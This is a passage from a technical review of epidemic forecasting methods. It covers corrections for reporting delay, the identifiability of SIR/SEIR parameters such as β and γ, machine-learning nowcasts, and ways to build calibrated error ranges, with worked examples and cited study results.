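Beesley and colleagues compared forecasts with and without a correction for reporting delay for two diseases. Only about 5% of Puerto Rico's dengue cases were on record within a week of diagnosis, while the first weekly report of influenza-like illness in the United States contained 70 to 90% of the eventual total. They used a standard time-series model and a more flexible Bayesian one to predict the current week and one and four weeks ahead.

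Without correction for reporting delay, the 95% intervals contained between 2% and 60% of outcomes, depending on the disease, model and horizon. Every correction method based on the delay distribution raised coverage for dengue and national flu, with similar or smaller forecast errors. Simply dividing reported cases by the fraction reported so far was unstable for dengue. When 5% of cases have been reported, each extra early report adds 20 cases to the nowcast, so a few reports more or less can change the forecast a lot.

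Some forecasters discard the latest data to avoid errors from reporting delay. This helped for dengue but not for national flu. In Beesley and colleagues' simulations, dropping the latest weeks worked better than using them uncorrected only when the first report included less than about half of the eventual cases. Correcting the data with the right delay distribution worked better than either approach, even when the first report included only 5% of the eventual cases.

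Wolffram and colleagues compared three ways of handling incomplete recent counts in forecasts of German hospital admissions from November 2023 to September 2024. They tested a seasonal time-series model, a gradient-boosting model (a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) and a neural network. Using histories completed by a nowcast gave better forecasts than using the raw counts or dropping the latest week, mainly at short horizons. For the time-series model, dropping the latest week was slightly better for forecasts three and four weeks ahead.

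Wolffram and colleagues also ran the models on the final counts, which no forecaster would have had at the time. The forecasts improved only slightly, and the two machine-learning models did a little worse at some horizons. They suspect that the spread of the nowcast had widened ranges that were otherwise too narrow. If so, the nowcast partly made up for uncertainty that the models had left out elsewhere. The test covers a single season, when reporting was much more stable than during the COVID-19 pandemic.

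Ma and colleagues had no record of how the counts were revised for their eight regions in the first COVID-19 wave, so they inferred the delays from a mismatch between the reported numbers of deaths, recoveries and infectious people. In a simple epidemic model, daily deaths and recoveries are both proportional to the number of infectious people, so all three should peak together. In Spain, however, reported deaths peaked on 1 April 2020 and the reported number of infectious people peaked on 23 April. They tried ten million random combinations of delay distributions and kept the one that best aligned the three series.

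Removing the inferred delays before fitting the model, then adding them back to the forecast, cut the forecast error by up to 50%. The error fell most in Denmark, by nearly half, but only a little in Germany and hardly at all in Wuhan and Hubei. The method may have done poorly in Hubei because the delays changed as daily testing capacity there rose from 200 people to 2,000 by 27 January.

The gains depend on the epidemic model being right about timing. If the time from infection to death differs from the time from infection to recovery, the method attributes the difference to reporting delay. It can also estimate only the differences between the three delays, so it cannot detect a delay common to all three.

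Methods that estimate the current reproduction number (Rt) from incomplete data also differ widely in accuracy. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* compared six of them on simulated flu data, refitting each week to the data available at the time. For the latest seven days of the more irregular epidemic, the average error in Rt was about 0.04 for the paper's own method and for EpiNow2, a much slower Bayesian program, and 0.06 to 0.07 for the other four. The methods differed more in the accuracy of their ranges. The paper's measure of the gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.06 for its own method, 0.17 for EpiNow2 and 0.26 to 0.54 for the rest.

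### Delay patterns that differ between places and change over time

A delay distribution estimated for one age group may not suit another, even within the same country. Johnson and colleagues found that German COVID-19 admissions took an average of 3.7 days to be recorded for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. They also compared weighted interval scores across age groups for several variations of their default method.

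| Change to the default nowcast | Change in weighted interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Estimate each day of the week separately | −7% |
| Use twice as much past data | −6% |
| Use only days with complete reports | +4% |
| Use half as much past data | +8% |
| Borrow delays and error sizes from national data | +14% |

For children under five, borrowing the national delays more than doubled the score. They were too long for this group, so the nowcasts were too high. This group also had the fewest cases, and borrowing looks attractive when cases are few.

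No method was best in every case. Estimating each weekday separately improved the nowcasts for older people but worsened them for both age groups under 15, which had fewer cases and a less regular weekly pattern. On norovirus reports from England in the winter of 2023/24, Johnson and colleagues' default method did worse than a model with its own weekday effects that the UK Health Security Agency had designed for those data.

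Beesley and colleagues found that correcting for reporting delay helped least with state-level flu in the United States. With the Bayesian forecasting model, using the raw counts was the best of seven methods 25% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance. In some states, reporting had changed substantially from one season to the next, and correction based on past seasons made the forecasts worse. A forecaster working on a single region faces the same risk, whereas local changes partly cancel out in national data.

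Beesley and colleagues then simulated such changes, including a jump from 5% to 50% in the share of cases in the first report. The jump came in the final season, while the correction still assumed 5%. The nowcasts were far too high, and the 95% intervals contained only 10 to 60% of outcomes. When the share fell from 50% to 5% instead, the correction was too weak, but the forecasts were still better than with no correction. Correcting too little is therefore the safer mistake, because assuming 5% when the truth is 50% makes the estimate ten times too high, while the opposite mistake leaves out at most 90% of the count.

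To fix this, they estimated the delays from only the last few weeks, comparing each week's early counts with the latest counts for the same week. The latest counts are also slightly incomplete, so this method tends to correct too little. In the simulations with a sudden change, it raised the coverage of one-week forecasts from under 20% to about 95%.

Bajaj and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated an outbreak in which the average delay fell from 12 days to 5. When they assumed a constant delay, their estimates of recent cases were too high and their estimate of the reproduction number was slightly too high. On real data from a Dutch measles outbreak, they allowed the delay to change between three periods, but their ranges still sometimes missed the true values. They suspected this was because reports arrived in bunches, which their delay model did not allow for.

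### Machine-learning nowcasts

A machine-learning model can let the distribution of reporting delays depend on the place, the patient and the calendar. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) do this in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*. They fill in the missing reports using the current estimates, refit one model for how many cases occur and another for how long reports take, then repeat both steps. They compared a conventional regression, a neural network and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, within this procedure.

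XGBoost, a neural network and a conventional regression were trained on 133,157 COVID-19 cases in Argentina with symptoms starting between May 2020 and 1 October 2021, and tested on 171,384 cases from the following three and a half months. Reporting delays differed between provinces such as Buenos Aires, Salta and Chubut. The delays had two peaks, at zero and three days, because clinical diagnoses were recorded at once while laboratory tests took longer. Reporting also dropped at weekends and on public holidays, such as 8 December 2021. XGBoost fitted the test period best, and the neural network did worse than the conventional regression.

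Reporting was faster in the test period than in the training period, so all three models underestimated the share of cases that arrived early. A nowcast based on such estimates would be too high. Wilsens and colleagues attribute the faster reporting to growing familiarity with testing and smoother administration, neither of which was in their data. They did not test the effect on forecasts.

Their simulations show that flexible models can also fit missing reports as a calendar effect. The last two days of the simulated data were the last day of one month and the first day of the next. Counts for those days were low only because reports were missing, but the models linked the low counts to the turn of the month, which had no real effect on cases. The loop then filled in too few cases. XGBoost partly recovered, but the other two models did not. The more calendar variables a model has, the more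 ways it can fit missing reports as a real fall in cases.

### Training and testing on the data as they stood

Agencies revise their counts for weeks, so every past date has several versions of the data. A model trained on final counts treats the latest count as complete. In the worked region, it would treat today's incomplete count of 120 like a final count of 120. Testing on final counts hides this mistake because the test data contain no incomplete counts.

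Forecasters should train and test a model on the data that were available on each forecast date. Wolffram and colleagues did this by leaving the latest, incomplete weeks out of the training data for their machine-learning models. When forecasting, they replaced those weeks with the nowcast's estimates of the complete counts. Such tests need archived versions of the data. The German agency's public archive starts in September 2023, and the researchers could use PDF reports to reconstruct national figures, but not figures by age, back to early that year. They could therefore test only one season and had to use the national delay pattern for every age group. The resulting age-group nowcasts had ranges that were clearly too narrow for the latest two weeks.

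Forecasters also need to score every forecast against data that has had the same amount of time for revision. If they use today's version of the data throughout, older forecasts are compared with more thoroughly revised counts than recent forecasts are. Wolffram and colleagues scored each week against its count after four weeks of revisions, and Johnson and colleagues used the data available 40 days after each nowcast.

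Revisions can also lower counts. In Vermont's flu data for 2017–2018, counts often fell with each new version, which can happen when an agency removes a clinic from its totals. Bajaj and colleagues' method assumes that counts only rise, so it can't represent these decreases. Beesley and colleagues' method allows for them by letting the share reported so far exceed 100%.

A region that has kept no old versions of its case counts cannot build a reporting triangle to estimate its delays. Beesley and colleagues suggest rerunning the forecast under several plausible delay distributions, or using an outside signal such as internet searches if it tracks final case counts well. In their simulations of the first approach, errors in the assumed delays did fairly little harm when most cases were reported early. When the first report included fewer than 10% of cases, even a slightly wrong assumption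 greatly reduced coverage.

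## Can one region's case counts pin these quantities down?

Case counts from a single region usually determine the growth rate r within weeks. They rarely determine β, γ or R0 before the epidemic peaks, and sometimes not even after it ends. Many combinations of these values fit the past counts almost equally well but give different forecasts once conditions change.

### Structural and practical identifiability

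A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. A model is structurally identifiable if no two sets of parameter values would produce exactly the same noise-free observations. It is practically identifiable if forecasters can estimate its parameters from the data they have, which are noisy and end at the present.

The SIR model, which is the SEIR model without its exposed state, shows the difference. Early in an epidemic, its number of infectious people is approximately I(0)e^((β−γ)t). As with Hubei's counts, raising β and γ by the same amount leaves this curve unchanged, so if growth were exactly exponential, even perfect data could not separate the two. They can be separated only because the number of susceptible people falls. The growth rate is βS − γ, where S is the susceptible share of the population, so it drops by β times the share already infected. A perfect record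 of that slowdown would reveal β.

The SEIR model is also structurally identifiable, but Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, found that estimation fails in practice when the only data are case counts from before the peak. Zhang, Ponce and colleagues (2021), in *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, cite a survey of 255 COVID-19 models in which about a third were not structurally identifiable, meaning that even perfect data could not determine all their parameters.

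### Why β and γ trade off

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an SIR epidemic in ten million people with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, roughly matching New York City before its March 2020 lockdown. They added random noise to the daily infections up to about the peak, on day 120, and fitted the model, repeating this 1,000 times. The true R0 was 3, but the estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the epidemic had infected more than half the population by the end of the data.

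The estimates of β and γ lay close to the line β − γ = 0.14. On that line R0 = 1 + 0.14/γ, so the two extremes correspond to mean infectious periods of about 6 and 29 days.

The reason lies in the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts under a given set of parameter values. Suppose a forecaster raises β and γ by 0.04 each. Growth stays at 0.14 a day, and every day's infections rise by the same 19%. If only β rises by 0.04, growth becomes 0.18 a day, and by day 60 the model predicts 13 times as many infections. The likelihood therefore collapses when β − γ changes and barely moves when it doesn't. Melikechi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest gap between two epidemic curves whose parameters are a distance ε apart:

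$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,(\beta-\gamma)}\left(e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}-1\right) i_0$$

Here i₀ is the infectious share of the population at the start. The smallest gap occurs along the line, and the formula holds until about 80% of the way to the peak.

Even the constant 19% is informative only if the forecaster knows how many people were infected at the start and what share of infections the region reports. Melikechi and colleagues assumed both were known. A real forecaster usually knows neither, so starting the model with 16% fewer infections can cancel the 19%. Then only the slowdown in growth can separate β from γ. By day 80 of the simulated epidemic, with 1% of people infected, the slowdown had lowered the growth rate only from 0.140 to 0.138.

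The width of the range also depends on the noise, which had a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day, more than the true daily count until about day 85. In a second calculation, Melikechi and colleagues asked how large an error in γ could go undetected in 60 days of counts. A standard test would miss an error of about 0.045 half the time, so a true infectious period of 9 or 41 days could be mistaken for 14. The paper describes the noise here as 20% of new cases, but its formula applies the 20% to the number of infectious people, which makes the noise about as large as each day's new cases. If the noise were 20% of new cases, the same formula would narrow the range to about 13 to 16 days. Even this narrower range assumes that the starting number and the reported fraction are known.

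The best fit to real case counts can have absurd parameter values. For New York City's first two weeks, Melikechi and colleagues assumed that the city reported 5% of infections and got β = 4.82 and γ = 4.22. The difference between the two reflects how fast reported cases grew, but a γ of 4.22 would mean that people were infectious for less than six hours on average.

### Infections that nobody counts

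The same trade-off affects quantities that no one observes, such as the number of infected people without symptoms. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, measure how badly. They split a model's curves into measured ones, m, and hidden ones, h, and change the parameters p by a small amount δp. The curves then move by

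$$\|\delta m\|^2 = \delta p^T M\,\delta p \qquad \|\delta h\|^2 = \delta p^T H\,\delta p$$

The matrices M and H record how strongly each curve responds to each parameter. Gallo and colleagues find the direction of δp that moves the measured curves least, which plays the same role as the line in Melikechi and colleagues' simulation. They then calculate three numbers. The measured sensitivity is how far the measured curves move in that direction. The hidden sensitivity is how far the hidden curves move in the same direction. The amplification is the most that the hidden curves can move for a given movement of the measured ones. (The paper's symbols for them are σ, η and μ, but its σ has nothing to do with the exposed-to-infectious rate.)

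The table gives their results for four versions of a small model with separate groups for people with and without symptoms.

| Measured sensitivity (high is good) | Hidden sensitivity (low is good) | Amplification (low is good) | What the measured data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.2 | Parameters and hidden infections |
| 0.0096 | 0.012 | 34 | Hidden infections but not parameters |
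| 0.091 | 1.4 | 15 | Parameters but not hidden infections |
| 0.013 | 0.36 | 29 | Neither |

In the third row, the hidden infections are uncertain even though the parameters are fairly well determined, because small errors in the parameters cause large errors in the estimated infections. A tight range for γ or R0 therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of total infections.

Gallo and colleagues also fitted a nine-compartment model to Italy's official data on people isolated at home, in hospital, recovered and dead. They ran the fit twice with different allowed ranges of parameter values, and both versions matched the data equally well. One had practically no undetected asymptomatic infections at any point, while the other had a peak of 25,343 on day 26.

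Early forecasts for Wuhan suffered from the same problem. They put the peak anywhere from mid-February to late March 2020 and total infections anywhere from 50,000 to millions, according to Han (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of the COVID-19 Epidemics*. Roda, Varughese, Han and Li had argued in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?* (2020) that non-identifiability was the main reason for the spread. In their SIR model, infectious people leave the infectious state by recovering, at rate γ, or by getting a diagnosis, at rate d. Daily confirmed cases early on are then

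$$d\,I(0)\,e^{(\beta-d-\gamma)t}$$

Raising β and d by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, and a smaller I(0) keeps the case counts at the same level. If γ is 0.1, one infection in six is diagnosed when d is 0.02 a day, and half are when d is 0.1. Both values can produce the same early case curve, but total infections are three times as high with the lower one. Han's thesis shows two such pairs of β and d that fit Wuhan's counts equally well but produce curves that diverge afterwards.

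Roda and colleagues also compared SIR and SEIR fits using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The SIR model scored much better. This means only that Wuhan's confirmed cases held too little information to justify the SEIR model's extra parameters, not that COVID-19 has no latent period.

A Bayesian fit can usefully show the whole set of plausible combinations, but where the data cannot distinguish among them, the answer depends on the prior. *From apparent to true* (Hackenberger, 2020) therefore overstates the case in describing its Bayesian fitting method as overcoming non-identifiability.

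### How long estimates take to settle

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much more plausible the true value of each quantity became as daily data arrived. They simulated a fast SIR epidemic that peaks after about nine days, with very little observation noise. By the peak, the true growth rate, peak size and peak date were each on average more than 20 times as plausible as at the start. The plausibility of the true R0 and final size rose almost as slowly as that of the true β and γ.

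Case and colleagues describe three phases. During exponential growth, the data quickly limit the parameters to combinations with the right growth rate. As growth slows, the data show the size and date of the peak. γ becomes clear gradually, and only during the decline, when cases fall at a rate approaching γ. The remaining wrong combinations can then be ruled out. Raising the number of observations from 10 to 40 within the same period before the peak added little information. Mild outbreaks were harder to learn from than severe ones, so case counts from a region that controls its epidemic well will be less informative.

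Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose an index for comparing such results. For a parameter with a 95% confidence interval from L to U, the Practical Identifiability Index is

$$\text{PII} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the upper limit is ten times the lower one. Karami and colleagues call a parameter tightly constrained when this measure is below 0.1 and poorly constrained when it is 1 or more. For Yang and colleagues' interval for Hubei's γ, 0.0721 to 0.238, the measure is 0.52. In simulated SEIR epidemics, the measure for β usually fell below 1 within 10 to 30 days when β was the only unknown. Estimating β, γ and σ together typically took 30 to 70 days.

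The index measures only the width of an interval. Of 135 combinations of model, noise and parameter, 104 were tightly constrained, but in 27 of those the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The width also depends on the noise model. Karami and colleagues fitted an SEIR model with an unknown reported fraction to the 1918 flu epidemic in San Francisco. With 63 days of data and Poisson noise, the upper limit for the reported fraction was about 2% above the lower one. With negative binomial noise, the interval for γ reached zero, which makes its index infinite.

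Even case counts from a whole wave may not be enough to determine these quantities. In *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026) fitted the SIR model to New York City's entire Omicron wave, from November 2021 to February 2022, and found two nearly overlapping curves.

| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Mean infectious period | 2.9 days | 25.6 days |
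| R0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Error of the fit | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Growth rate at the start | 0.174 per day | 0.175 per day |
| Rate of decline at the end | 0.130 per day | 0.038 per day |
| Share of the modelled population infected | 59% | 99.6% |

Fits to London's Omicron wave gave infectious periods of 1.9 and 29.1 days. Shayak and colleagues prove that, with perfect data, the ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial growth rate determines R0 exactly. But the two New York curves differ visibly only in the tail, where there are few cases. Shayak and colleagues' result is more pessimistic than Case and colleagues' partly because they also fit the scale of the epidemic, which represents the unknown reported fraction and population, while Case and colleagues assumed a known testing rate.

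### One past, several futures

In the worked region, suppose the latent period is 5 days but the infectious period could be 3, 5 or 10 days. The forecaster refits β each time so that cases grow at 0.10 a day. Then, on the day of the forecast, people halve their contacts. The SEIR equations give these reported cases a day:

| Infectious period | Fitted β | R0 | Day 14, no change | Day 14, contacts halved | Day 28, contacts halved |
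|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.65 | 1.95 | 811 | 114 | 110 |
| 5 days | 0.45 | 2.25 | 811 | 143 | 170 |
| 10 days | 0.30 | 3.00 | 811 | 182 | 279 |

The middle row alone, with the generous negative binomial scatter used earlier, gives a day-28 range of about 128 to 211. The forecasts from the other two rows fall outside that range, even though those rows fit the past just as well. The error range has to include forecasts from all the combinations that the data allow.

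Many modellers look for those combinations by simulation. They take the best-fitting curve, add independent random noise to each day's count, refit the model many times and report the spread of the estimates. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, tested this method on simulated SIR epidemics in populations of 1,000, where each infection and recovery was a separate random event. They built regions of β and γ values that should have contained the true pair 68% of the time.

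| How the noisy data were simulated | Share of 68% regions containing the truth, across 16 epidemics |
|---|---|
| Independent noise of 10% | 0 to 28% |
| Independent noise of 20% | 1 to 74% |
| Chance in each infection and recovery | 63 to 77% |
| One smooth curve, randomly shifted in time and rescaled | 60 to 79% |

Independent noise understates the uncertainty because it averages out over many days, whereas the effects of chance in transmission carry over from one day to the next. In one comparison, the estimates of β had a relative spread of 9.64% with chance events and only 1.00% with independent 10% noise. The method in the last row is nearly as good as simulating every event and takes much less computation. The problem shrinks in large populations with fast transmission and was worst when R0 was low. Melikechi and colleagues' simulation used independent noise, so it left out the uncertainty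 that comes from chance in transmission.

### Does a pure learner escape?

A neural network that maps past counts to future counts has no β or γ to estimate incorrectly. This avoids the problem for a two-week forecast under unchanged conditions, but an SEIR model avoids it too, because all three fits in the worked region give the same forecast, 811.

The difficulty returns at longer horizons or under changed conditions, even for models without γ. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) note that curve-fitting models with little or no disease mechanism also depend on identifiable parameters. Karami and colleagues tested one such model, a logistic growth curve, and its parameter for final epidemic size generally stayed uncertain by a factor of ten or more until the data reached the peak.

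The worked region's rising counts don't distinguish the three rows of the table. A neural network trained on those counts will still output one number for day 28. That number depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and when its developers stopped training, none of which is evidence about the region.

Training on many regions adds information, since some of them will have reduced contacts and recorded what followed. But the forecasts then rely on the assumption that the new region will respond as those regions did. Hybrid models use outside information more explicitly. Rama and colleagues estimated R0 accurately with a network that had the true latent and infectious periods built in, so little except the growth rate had to be estimated from the data.

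### What helps, and the price of a wrong value

Gallo and colleagues prove that measuring one more of a model's curves, or knowing one more of its parameters, never makes the remaining parameters harder to identify. In Karami and colleagues' SEIR simulations, adding counts of currently infectious and recovered people to new-case counts often cut the uncertainty in γ and σ from more than tenfold to less than tenfold. Serosurveys help in the same way by measuring total infections.

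However, a new data series often adds an unknown. Hospital admissions, for instance, add the ratio of admissions to infections. *Sensitivity and identifiability analysis of COVID-19 pandemic models*, a study of Russia's Novosibirsk region, found that data on daily diagnoses, critical cases and recoveries could be used to determine how contagious the virus was, but gave much less consistent estimates of the death rate and of the share of critical patients who needed a ventilator.

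A known change in behaviour can also help to identify the infectious period. In the worked example, two weeks after contacts halve, reported cases would be about 114, 143 or 182 a day, depending on the infectious period. The forecaster gets this evidence only after the decision to cut contacts, and can use it only if someone has measured how far contacts fell.

When the data cannot determine every parameter, Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing some of them or choosing another model. Their workflow also allows a forecaster to leave a parameter undetermined if the quantity being forecast doesn't depend on it. The best values for fixed parameters come from local patients. Bardelli halved the forecast error in Pavia by fixing γ this way.

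If the fixed value is wrong, the error does not show in the fit. Suppose a forecaster studying Melikechi and colleagues' simulated epidemic fixes γ at 0.10 instead of the true 0.07. The fitted β rises to 0.24 to keep the growth rate at 0.14, and the curve matches the early counts as well as before, but R0 comes out at 2.4 instead of 3. If the data put the growth rate between 0.138 and 0.142, the range for R0 is 2.38 to 2.42, which is narrow but excludes the true value. A government relying on this estimate would expect a 60% cut in contacts to lower the reproduction number to 0.96 and end the epidemic, but the number would actually be 1.2 and infections would keep growing.

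## How is an error range built for a model trained on one region?

Forecasters can build an error range by giving every uncertain input a probability distribution, running the forecast many times and reporting the spread. This range leaves out any source of error they didn't think of. They can also measure how far the model's past forecasts missed and allow the same distance around the next one. Past misses reflect all sources of error, but only as they affected past forecasts, and a single region has few of those.

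### Drawing all four assumptions at once

Monte Carlo propagation varies all the assumptions together, by drawing random values for them again and again. For the worked region, a forecaster would:

1. Draw a value for γ and for σ, a path for the reported fraction ρ over past and future weeks, and a delay distribution, each from a distribution that reflects the evidence.
2. Correct the recent counts for the drawn delays and the drawn changes in ρ, then refit β.
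3. Run the SEIR equations forward to day 14 and multiply the new infections by that day's ρ, which gives an expected number of reported cases.
4. Draw an actual count at random around the expected number.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times, sort the counts and report the two values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

If forecasters skip the refit in step 2, the range comes out too wide, because uncertainty in γ and σ widens it as much as if β came from another region. The number of draws matters less. Chance moves each end of the range by about 2% with 1,000 draws and about 6% with 100.

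A shortcut on the logarithmic scale shows where the width comes from. During exponential growth, the expected count F on day 14 depends on today's corrected count C, the growth rate and the change in ρ:

$$\log F = \log C + 14r + \log\frac{\rho_{14}}{\rho_0}$$

Errors in the three terms add up, and if they are independent, so do their variances. Suppose the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.01 a day, which is about four times as uncertain as the tight fit in the first section. Over 14 days that contributes 0.14. Let drift in ρ contribute another 0.14 and the delay correction 0.10, which is roughly a 10% error in today's count. The total variance is

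$$0.14^2 + 0.14^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.0492$$

and its square root is 0.222. The 95% range is 811 multiplied and divided by e^(1.96 × 0.222), or about 525 to 1,250 reported cases a day. Uncertainty in growth alone would give 616 to 1,067.

Uncertainty in the growth rate and random drift in ρ each account for 40% of the variance, and the delay correction accounts for 20%. Even a perfect estimate of the growth rate would leave a range of 579 to 1,136. The shares change with the forecast horizon because an error in the growth rate builds up in proportion to time, drift in ρ builds up with the square root of time, and an error in correcting today's count for delays stays the same size.

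| Horizon | Share from growth | Share from drift in ρ | Share from delay correction | Multiply and divide the forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.36 |
| 14 days | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.54 |
| 28 days | 61% | 31% | 8% | 2.01 |

Better nowcasts therefore help most with next week's forecast, and a better growth estimate helps most with next month's.

The three errors may not be independent. A forecaster who assumes slower reporting than the region has will inflate the latest counts most, which raises both today's level and the fitted growth rate. If those two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by 2 × 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014, and the range widens to about 495 to 1,330. A correlation of −0.5 would narrow it to about 560 to 1,170. The full procedure accounts for much of this correlation, because each drawn delay distribution affects both the level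 and the growth rate in the same run.

γ and σ have no term in the sum because refitting β cancels them, as long as conditions stay the same. The range does include the 604 cases a day that followed a 10% fall in β, but only by luck, since nothing in the procedure allowed for a change in behaviour. If people halved their contacts, the count would be about 143.

### When the equations are in doubt

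Propagation also assumes that the model has the right form. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* fitted four growth curves to 21 running totals of cases from the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Gompertz curve, an S-shape that slows quickly and then levels off over a long tail, performed best. The Richards curve, which has an adjustable shape, nearly matched it, but only because its shape parameter had hit a preset limit. Without the limit, its error was smaller and it levelled off above 24,000 cases. The researchers concluded that the data could not determine the outbreak's final size. A range calculated from the Gompertz curve alone would not reflect that uncertainty.

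One way to build an error range is to forecast with several versions of the model and pool the results. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) compared this kind of ensemble with "plug-in" forecasts, which use a single fitted version. It used simulated epidemics from an SIR model with an extra parameter, the order, which sets how strongly the distant past affects today's rate of change. Early counts barely constrain the order. The epidemic peaked on day 95, and the ranges were meant to have 90% coverage. With 80 days of data and Poisson noise, the ensemble's ranges contained 91% of daily counts and 95% of peaks. With 60 days, the ensemble still did much better than the plug-in forecasts, but its ranges contained only 67% of daily counts and 55% of peaks, so pooling did not make up for the missing data.

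### How much scatter to add

Step 4 of the procedure needs a distribution for the scatter around the expected count. Epidemiologists call counts overdispersed when they vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Two common methods model this extra variance. The quasi-Poisson method sets the variance at φ times the mean. The usual negative binomial sets it at μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and a smaller k means more scatter.

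Forecasters can estimate φ from the fit. They take the squared gap between each observed and fitted count, divide it by the fitted count, and average the results with a small correction for the number of fitted parameters. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* widens its intervals this way. But two weeks of daily counts give only a rough estimate. With normally distributed scatter, the true variance could be anywhere from half to 2.6 times the estimate.

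The form of the variance matters as well as its size. At 200 reported cases a day, a negative binomial with k = 100 has a variance of 200 + 400 = 600. This is three times the mean, so a model whose variance is φ times the mean, with φ = 3, describes today's scatter equally well. By day 14, the two models give different variances.

| Scatter around an expected 811 cases | 95% range |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 755 to 867 |
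| Variance three times the mean | 714 to 908 |
| Negative binomial, k = 100 | 643 to 979 |
| Negative binomial, k = 10 | about 390 to 1,390 |

Adding the scatter for k = 100 to the propagated range widens it only from 525–1,250 to about 500–1,310, because the other errors are larger. With k = 10, scatter would be the largest source of error.

*Fractional Order or False Memory* also tested negative binomial counts with k = 10. At a nominal 90%, the plug-in ranges contained 50 to 60% of daily counts, compared with 87 to 88% for the ensemble. The plug-in ranges were too narrow because they ignored uncertainty in the model, even though they used the right noise distribution and the true k, which a real forecaster would have to estimate.

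### Bootstrap and Bayesian draws

Step 1 draws γ and σ from separate distributions, but when a forecaster estimates several parameters from the same counts, the errors in those estimates are correlated. Bootstrap and Bayesian fits both produce whole sets of parameter values that reflect these correlations.

Mattamira and Prosper Feldman tested the parametric bootstrap, in which the forecaster refits the model to many noisy copies of its best-fitting curve and runs each refitted model forward. The method needs no prior, but it assumes that the fitted curve is close to the truth, and its ranges are too narrow if real errors carry over from week to week and the added noise does not. A moving-block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive weeks, keeps some of this carryover.

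In a Bayesian fit, a sampling program draws combinations of parameter values in proportion to their probability given the prior and the counts. Suppose epidemics in comparable regions grew at 0.15 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the forecaster uses this as the prior for the example region. If the local counts give a growth rate of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the prior has little effect. The combined estimate is 0.105 and the central forecast is 870. If there are only a few days of counts and the standard deviation of the local estimate is 0.03, the prior has as much weight as the counts, so the combined estimate is 0.125 and the central forecast is about 1,150.

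Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, compared the two methods using the same models and assuming normally distributed errors for both. One test used a simulated SEIR epidemic in 100,000 people, with an R0 of 2 and a reported fraction of 0.5. They fitted the first 50 to 90 days and forecast the next 10 and 30. When the data ended on day 70, just after the peak, the frequentist method's 95% ranges, built by bootstrap, contained none of the outcomes in the 10-day forecast and 30% in the 30-day forecast. The Bayesian ranges contained all of the outcomes in both.

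Karami and colleagues link the failure to biased parameter estimates. Their bootstrap, as they describe it, also takes the range from the refitted curves without adding observation noise. The result is a range for the expected count, which would be too narrow even with an unbiased fit. Each coverage figure comes from consecutive days of one simulated epidemic, so a single bad fit can produce 0% coverage.

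The bootstrap often had lower forecast errors and weighted interval scores than the Bayesian fits, and it did well after the peak of real outbreaks. The Bayesian fits were more accurate before the peak, particularly with uniform priors, which treat every value within set limits as equally likely.

Uniform priors are not neutral, however. For the 1918 flu in San Francisco, one version let β take any value from 0 to 2 and γ any value from 0 to 1. Since R0 is β/γ, these priors put a 25% probability on an R0 below 1, which would mean no epidemic, and a 10% probability on an R0 above 10. Earlier studies had estimated R0 at between 2 and 3. A forecaster should draw from the priors and check what epidemics they imply before adding data.

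### Ranges that a network learns directly

A purely data-driven network has no γ or σ to draw, so its developers can instead train it to output the ends of the range. They do this with the quantile loss, a penalty for missing a chosen percentile. For a percentile q (written as a fraction), a forecast ŷ and an outcome y, the penalty is

$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ (1-q)(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases}$$

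If the network gives 1,000 cases as its 95th percentile, the penalty is 95 when 1,100 cases occur and 5 when 900 occur. Raising the output by one case lowers the penalty by 0.95 each time the outcome is above the output and adds 0.05 each time it is below. The decreases and increases cancel out when one outcome in twenty is above the output, which is the definition of the 95th percentile.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it needs many examples of extreme outcomes. In three years of weekly data from one region, only about eight weeks should lie above the 95th percentile, and they may all belong to the same wave. A flexible network can memorise those weeks, so its ranges look right on the training data but fail in the next wave.

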